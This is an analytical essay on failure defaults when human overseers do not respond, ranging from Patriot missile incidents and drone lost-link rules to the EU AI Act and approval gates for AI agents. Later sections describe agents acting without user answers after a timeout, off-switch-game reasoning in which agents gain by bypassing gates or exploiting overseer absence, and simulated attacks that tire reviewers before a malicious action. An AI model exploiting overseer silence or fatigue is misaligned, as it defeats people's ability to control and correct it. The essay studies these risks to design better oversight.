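With the launchers on standby, the system failed closed, because nothing could fire without an order. But a single order both readied a launcher and allowed it to fire. The director expected to make a separate decision about firing, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode before readying the launchers would have left that decision to the director, at the risk of reacting too slowly to a real missile.

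An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considered a reprimand unjustified and doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically authorised a shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so a slow answer would now let a missile through. In Hawley's view, this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

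### Was firing the wrong default?

The same system performed well against the missiles it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, yet these two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units.

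Whether a system should fire on an unanswered alarm depends partly on *p*, the probability that the alarm is real. Firing causes fewer expected deaths than holding fire if

*p* × (deaths if a missile gets through) > (1 − *p*) × (deaths if the system hits a friendly aircraft).

If those numbers are 20 and 2, for example, firing is better when *p* is above 2/22, or about 9%. US units engaged ten targets as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were real. They engaged one as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. One case is far too few to estimate *p*, but the British inquiry also thought the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too loose. A designer could therefore have the system fire on one kind of alarm if the operator does not answer, and hold fire on another.

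The Army had also done little to prepare crews to object. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that operational tests had revealed classification errors, but that operators' training did not include this information. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), controllers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

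The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That requires them to stay alert for rare errors, which Hawley considers unreasonable to expect of people. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training.

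### Directive 3000.09: old approvals and new targets

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

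The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's policy explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves if communications failed or deteriorated. If an operator selects one tank and the link then fails, the weapon may still attack that tank, but not a second one that comes into view.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that sentence. Its definitions lead to a similar result, because a weapon that picked its own target after losing the link would count as autonomous. With some exceptions, autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. But engineers now have to infer the rule for lost communications, which the 2012 version stated outright.

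The 2023 version also limits how long an approval lasts. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. Otherwise it must break off or get further input from the operator, and if the link is down, it can only break off. This resembles an expiry date on an approval for a database change.

Such a limit matters because some weapons can already continue an attack without contact with their operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that crashes into its target, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends drones to attack a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear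 whether the original approval still covers each tank.

The directive allows veto windows where approval would be too slow. An autonomous weapon needs no senior review if it defends bases, vehicles or ships against very fast or very numerous attacks, engages objects rather than people, and lets operators intervene. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify when used against missiles. The directive also requires weapons to do their job while reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, so they can't prevent mistakes by never firing. These two requirements correspond to liveness and safety in concurrent programs.

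These rules may have changed again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier couldn't act as a backup overseer that stops the system on its own.

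### Drones that lose their control link

Directive 3000.09 governs what a weapon may attack, but a drone that loses contact with its pilot also needs a rule for where to fly. A fixed-wing drone must keep moving to stay in the air, and one with rotors can hover only while its battery or fuel lasts. Neither can simply stop and wait, as the robotaxis in Wuhan did, so operators set a lost-link routine before take-off.

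| Routine | When it works | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: circle or hover | The link is likely to return soon. | The drone runs down its battery and occupies airspace that others need. |
| Return: fly to a set point and land | The route is clear and the drone can still tell where it is. | It hits an obstacle, crosses other traffic or finds that the landing point, such as a ship, has moved. |
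| Land: come down where it is | The ground below is clear, or the drone can't reach home. | It comes down on a road, in water or among people. |

Operators can combine these routines. Suppose a drone loses its link with 15 minutes of battery left and needs 10 minutes to fly home. If the operator wants to keep 3 minutes in reserve for landing, the drone can hover for 2 minutes and must then fly home if the link has not returned.

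Other people need to know the routine in advance because nobody can change it once the drone has lost its link. Air traffic controllers need the route, the height and the length of any hold to keep other aircraft clear. In the United States, a drone can broadcast the transponder code 7400 to signal to controllers that it has lost its link. The pilot needs to know where the drone will go in order to try to regain contact, and the ground crew needs to keep the landing area free. With this information, others can work around the drone, much as threads using a non-blocking algorithm can carry on while one of them is paused.

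A routine that was safe at take-off may be unsafe an hour later, so the pilot has to keep updating it during the flight. The routine can also fail. In August 2010, a Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland, and a software fault prevented it from returning as programmed. It entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

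A machine can also have different rules for different functions when its operator does not answer. An armed drone without a link may fly home while its weapons select no new targets. Likewise, an AI agent that loses contact with its overseer could finish undoing a partial database change but start no new payments.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people from camera footage. It excludes military systems and leaves cars and drones mainly to separate safety laws. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

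Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A provider therefore cannot treat every stop as harmless, since a system can stop in an unsafe state, as the robotaxis did when they halted in traffic. But the article does not expressly require the stop path to be independent of the system it stops.

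Paragraph 4 gives overseers the ability to act, but it doesn't set a deadline for acting or require the system to detect that nobody is there. Unless the provider or the organisation using the system adds such a rule, the system generally carries on when the overseer doesn't respond. If a system rejects 500 job applications a day and its only overseer is away for ten working days, 5,000 applicants could be rejected without effective oversight.

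Other parts of the act narrow this gap. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation that appointed one overseer and no deputy might well fail to meet this requirement, though the act doesn't mention deputies. Providers must also make their systems resilient to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people. The act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to do this. A regulator could read this requirement as covering an absent overseer, though the text is unclear.

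Paragraph 5 sets a stricter default for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. If either person does not answer, the organisation may not act, so the gate fails closed. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

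Requiring two answers makes delay more likely. If two reviewers each have a 90% chance of answering in time and their absences are unrelated, the chance that both do is 81%. If any two out of three reviewers are enough, the chance of getting two answers in time rises to about 97%. Paragraph 5 sets no time limit for the reviewers, so the organisation has to decide how long a match stays open and what happens to the person in the meantime. If security guards detain someone while they look for a second reviewer, they have arguably already acted on the match.

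Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Who sets the default, and who bears the harm

| Setting | What silence does | Who chose it | What harm it accepts |
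|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | The system holds fire. | US Army | An enemy missile may get through. |
| Patriot, automatic mode | The system fires. | US Army | It may destroy a friendly aircraft. |
| Patriot after the F/A-18 incident | The crew may not fire, even in self-defence. | US Air Force | An enemy missile may hit the crew or the people they protect. |
| Semi-autonomous weapon without a link | It may attack targets already selected, but no new ones. | US Department of Defense | It may miss new threats, or attack after the situation has changed. |
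| Drone without a link | It follows its lost-link routine. | The operator, within aviation rules | It may crash or disrupt other traffic. |
| High-risk AI system, Article 14(4) | It generally carries on. | Provider and user, because the EU set no default | Errors may continue until someone intervenes. |
| Remote biometric match, Article 14(5) | Nobody may act on it, unless an exemption applies. | EU legislators | A correct match may go unused. |

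The people at risk often have no say in the default, but they can sometimes avoid the danger if they know about it. The Tornado's crew followed the published speed and height for returning to base. The British inquiry found that the aircraft might have taken a different route if the planners had considered the location and reach of the Patriot batteries. A procedure also existed for aircraft that could not identify themselves, but the crew had no way of knowing they needed it. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warn the crew of any failure.

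## How human overseers differ from threads

Every default in the table above gives something up when the overseer is silent. A better gate could not avoid this, because the answer could be yes or no and only the overseer can give it. A paused thread, by contrast, delays work whose correct result is already fixed.

### Why no gate can guarantee both

Suppose a designer wants two guarantees from the gate on a company's payments. The agent must never make a payment the finance manager has not approved, and every request must eventually get a decision on its merits. The manager may have left for good and will never answer, or may just be slow and will refuse the payment at 4 PM.

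1. Suppose the agent stops waiting on Monday at some point, say 3 PM.
2. By 3 PM on Tuesday it has received exactly what it had received on Monday, which is nothing, so it does the same thing.
3. If it pays, the refusal on Tuesday arrives an hour after the money has gone.
4. If it cancels, it makes no unapproved payment, but it has decided on the basis of silence. It would also have cancelled a payment that the manager was about to approve.
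5. If it never stops waiting, Monday's request never gets a decision.

A later deadline doesn't help, because the overseer's refusal can always come an hour after it. Tossing a coin at the deadline doesn't help either, because whatever chance the agent has of paying on Monday is also the chance that it has already paid when a refusal arrives on Tuesday.

The argument assumes that the manager can take any length of time to answer and that nobody else can give the answer. A company can try to remove either assumption. If the manager answered every request within a day, a gate that waited a day would provide both guarantees, but people fall ill and miss messages. The second assumption holds for only some decisions.

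A designer can also choose a weaker guarantee, that every request ends within a day in a decision or a cancellation. A gate that fails closed, cancelling any request still unanswered after a day, meets this guarantee and prevents unapproved payments.

### The results from distributed computing

The argument resembles a theorem in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) about consensus, in which several computers have to agree on one of two values, such as whether to commit a database transaction. The paper assumes that every message arrives but may take any length of time, and that the computers have no synchronised clocks and so can't use time limits. It proves that if even one computer may stop without warning, no method can guarantee that the others ever decide.

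One step of the proof works much like the two afternoons. Each computer starts with a 0 or a 1. Suppose these starting values always fixed the outcome. We can start with a set of values that leads to 0 and change them one computer at a time until the outcome is 1, so one of those changes must flip the outcome. But if the computer whose value changed stops before sending anything, the others receive the same messages in both cases and must reach the same decision. Some set of starting values therefore leaves the outcome open. The rest of the proof shows that an unlucky order of messages can keep it open forever.

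Unlike the argument about gates, the theorem depends on the lack of clocks, and Fischer and colleagues stressed that more realistic assumptions about timing could make such problems solvable in practice. The argument about gates holds even if the agent has a perfect clock, because the manager has no deadline. The two also differ in who can decide. Computers seeking consensus can settle on either value as long as they agree, so the survivors can in principle decide without the one that stopped. At a gate, only the overseer can decide, so agents cannot approve a payment by agreeing among themselves to make it.

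This second difference limits what a failure detector can do for a gate. A failure detector reports which computers seem to have stopped. In the usual version, each computer regularly sends a message to show that it is running, and the others suspect it if the message is late. If the message then arrives, they drop the suspicion and allow more time in future. Chandra and Toueg (1996) proved in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* that consensus is possible even if the detector never stops making mistakes. It is enough that a majority of the computers keep running, that each stopped computer is eventually suspected for good by at least one running computer, and that at least one running computer is eventually no longer suspected by any other.

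A gate could use the same method, for example by checking whether the manager has been active in the last ten minutes. But even a perfect detector would show only that the manager had gone, not what the manager would have said. Detection can help the agent decide when to stop waiting and whom to ask instead.

The cost of a mistaken suspicion depends on what follows from it. In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms, suspecting a running computer can delay a decision but never makes it wrong, so time limits can be short. They contrast this with Isis, a toolkit that expelled any computer it suspected, even one that was still running. Since each mistake cost a computer, Isis needed much more cautious limits, of over ten seconds in the version of the time. The same trade-off applies to a gate:

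| What happens when time runs out | Cost if the overseer was only slow |
|---|---|
| The system also asks a deputy, and the first answer counts. | The deputy loses some time. |
| The system cancels the action. | Someone has to submit it again, or a useful action is lost. |
| The action goes ahead. | The action may happen against a refusal. |

A time limit of a few minutes may be reasonable for involving a deputy and far too short for going ahead.

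A version of Claude Code that Anthropic released on 1 July 2026 combined a short time limit with the riskiest response to silence, letting the agent decide. If the agent asked the user a question, such as which of two approaches to take, and got no answer within 60 seconds, the software told it that the user "may be away from keyboard" and that it should use its best judgement. According to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), the countdown was visible only for the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered part of a longer question, the software submitted that part and the model guessed the rest. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a user's account, reports that the agent made its own choice three times while the user was still thinking.

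Thariq, the developer who made the change, explained in an online discussion that unanswered questions had been stopping long jobs. Thariq had not designed the questions as "a safety gate", but acknowledged that some users treated them as one. Permission prompts were exempt from the time limit, but for users who had switched those prompts off, a question might be the only remaining check. About two days after the first complaint, Anthropic made the time limit optional and turned it off by default. Cursor, another coding tool, had removed a similar automatic skip, according to its reply to a user's report in June, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state*.

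### Nobody else can compute the answer

One thread can help another to finish, but an agent cannot supply its overseer's judgement. It can only predict that judgement, perhaps from past approvals, which are a poor guide and do not necessarily authorise the agent to approve later requests itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving.

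A deputy can judge the request, but may judge it differently from the finance manager. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had an AI model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and classify 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These reviewers were simulated, so real colleagues may agree more or less. Still, if the finance manager is cautious and the deputy pragmatic, whether a payment is approved could depend on who is at work.

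The strongest reply is that many gated decisions don't depend on one person's judgement. A deputy, or a program, can check the records as well as the manager can to see whether an invoice matches an order and falls within the budget. Such decisions nearly meet the conditions for helping, and the second assumption of the two-afternoon argument is false for them. The argument then applies only if neither the manager nor any of the stand-ins answers.

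Other decisions depend on one particular person's preference, as when an agent asks a user which of two designs to build. The agent's designer should therefore record, for each type of request, who else may answer it and by what standard. If only one person can answer, adding deputies will not help, so the agent needs to park the action and fall back on a safe default.

### People judge worse under load

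A heavy workload can make a human overseer's answer wrong as well as late. A thread computes the same sum on an overloaded machine as on an idle one, though it may finish later.

In Mackworth's experiments, people watched a simulated radar display for rare signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes (*Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*). *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause after more than 75 years. Hancock argues that the decline is largely a product of artificial laboratory tasks. In response, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring that found similar declines under realistic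 conditions.

This research applies most directly to overseers who have to notice something without being asked, such as a person with a veto window or a reviewer reading logs. When an approval prompt asks for a response, the greater danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In Anthropic's tester study, people blocked few of the dangerous commands they were shown, which is consistent with automation bias, although the study could not separate bias from fatigue.

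*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew that passing the checks did not prove the code correct, but they fixed the error in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking overseers at a gate how sure they are would therefore reveal little about whether they are right.

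Time was a better sign of whether participants fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the difference must be time spent making the repair, so a minimum reviewing time would not necessarily produce the same benefit.

Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a task whose checks had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people. Some tasks were also much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, planting a known error once a month will measure an overseer's attention but do little to maintain it.

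*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates how a reviewer's declining attention affects a gate. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, until from the 65th on it catches only 20% of dangerous actions. When the gate sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best setting sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50 reviews instead of 25, which two such reviewers taking turns would at least match, the best setting let 22% through. The decline is assumed, not measured in real people, and the actions were unusually hard to classify, but any reviewer who tires quickly enough will produce the same pattern.

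Overload at a lock shows up as longer waits. A tired overseer may answer as quickly as ever, or faster, so waiting time may not reveal the overload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and notes that it can continue unnoticed long before it causes a visible failure. A designer therefore needs to limit how many requests each overseer receives, not just how long requests wait, and should reserve those requests for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm and be hardest to undo.

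An alternative to fixed shifts is to detect when an overseer's attention is failing and hand over to someone else. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reports that air traffic control largely lacks systems that detect such lapses and respond automatically, even though a lapse there can kill people. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. Fixed shifts are cruder, but they don't depend on detecting lapses.

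The damage may also last beyond a single shift. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people who supervise a highly reliable system can lose the ability to predict what it will do, and then struggle to find the cause when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes a stronger claim, "Oversight degrades the overseer," and recommends that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

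In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, the paper argues that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Dissanayake and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that frequent users of agents were no better at fixing silent defects, whereas skilled programmers did better than beginners (57% against 17%, in groups of seven and six). This suggests that knowing the work matters more than practice with the tool, so there is reason to worry if overseers stop doing the work.

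### An agent may profit from silence

Programmers who set a time limit on a lock don't have to account for threads that deliberately wait for it to expire. An AI agent trained to complete tasks might learn to wait out an overseer's time limit if doing so helped it finish them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses when an agent has a reason to let a person stop it. The agent is unsure whether an action would be good for the person, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or let the person decide. If the agent's goal is to benefit the person and the person always decides correctly, letting them decide is never worse than the other two options. But the benefit shrinks as the agent becomes more certain whether the action is good.

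The original game assumes that the person is there to answer. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, and the gate treats silence as a refusal worth 0:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking if an answer is certain | Value of asking if the chance of an answer is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.55 |

The unsure agent still does better by asking, but because one request in ten goes unanswered, the confident agent does better by bypassing the gate, even though it shares the overseer's goals. Absent overseers therefore weaken an agent's reason to ask, so the gate has to be one the agent cannot bypass. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies a more general version, in which the person does not always oversee when the agent asks. Giving the overseer better information does not reliably solve the problem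 either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) constructs a case in which the agent defers less often when the human is better informed.

If silence counts as approval, the confident agent has no reason to avoid asking. It receives 9.5 when someone answers and 9 when nobody does, so asking is never worse than acting. The danger now comes from an agent that values the action regardless of what its overseer thinks. Suppose the action is worth 10 to this agent and the overseer would refuse it. A request is worth 1 to the agent on average when the overseer has a 90% chance of answering, but 9 at night, when the chance is 10%.

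An agent could also tire the overseer before attempting something harmful. In another simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, an attacker takes a series of harmless actions before a malicious one. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions for review, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. Sending only 26% delayed the attack but didn't prevent it, as it began to succeed after about 100 harmless actions.

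Agents may learn such behaviour without anyone intending it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that training agents on users' approvals rewards whatever tired people approve, such as confident, easily skimmed summaries. It also warns that an agent able to predict what overseers will miss could choose its explanations and timing accordingly. These are arguments and models, not observations of agents waiting for their overseers to be absent. But *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are already designed to look for another path after a refusal, and it would be a small step for them to treat the overseer's absence as one.

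The simplest protection is to ensure that silence never gives an agent more than a refusal would. Where a veto window is unavoidable, the agent should not control when it opens. Designers can make the clock run only while an overseer is on duty, and have a separate program choose the overseer and limit the number of requests. If the agent resubmits a refused request in a slightly different form, the request should go back to the person who refused it.

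### A refused action should not make progress

Non-blocking algorithms are designed for progress, which makes sense for a counter because every addition should happen. But some actions at an approval gate should not happen, so the share that get through is a poor measure of how well the gate works. A manager could raise that share by approving everything. For the same reason, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing productivity targets that discourage overseers from looking closely.

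Non-blocking designs are still useful when an overseer doesn't answer, because the rest of the system can make progress. A designer can guarantee that an overseer's silence never stops work that doesn't depend on the answer, since this doesn't require anyone to guess the answer. The payment agent meets this guarantee by setting a large invoice aside and releasing the account for other payments.

How much an agent gains by working while it waits for approval depends on how much work it can do without the answer. Suppose a job has ten steps of an hour each and the third needs approval. If four of the later steps don't use the third step's result, the agent has four hours of work to do while it waits, but if all of them use it, the agent has none.

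The agent could go further and prepare the dependent steps on a separate copy before the overseer answers, then discard them if the overseer refuses. This saves time if approval is likely. However, it may also pressure the overseer, who would have to throw away seven hours of finished work to say no. The request should therefore not mention how much work depends on it, unless that is relevant to the decision.

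### Responsibility cannot be rescheduled

A scheduler can move a thread from one processor to another, and nobody needs to know which processor did the calculation. But it matters which overseer approved a payment, because someone may later have to explain it, correct it or compensate the people it harmed.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which examines security incidents involving AI agents, describes how responsibility can disappear when several parties share a decision. The model provider, the server operator and the person who approves the action may each assume that preventing harm is someone else's job. The paper also says that a reviewer needs enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. A person who has none of these can still click "approve", which leaves the organisation with a named approver but no real check on the action.

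A deputy who receives a forwarded request therefore has to know that the decision is now theirs, and should not gain from approving it. If the deputy's bonus depends on the project that the payment funds, for example, the check will be faster but biased.

Automated reviewers and time limits also raise the issue of who is accountable. If a payment goes out at 3 AM because a veto window expired, the sleeping manager did not approve it, and the agent cannot be held accountable for it. The payment went out because someone had earlier decided to let silence count as approval, so the company should record who made that decision and which payments it covers.
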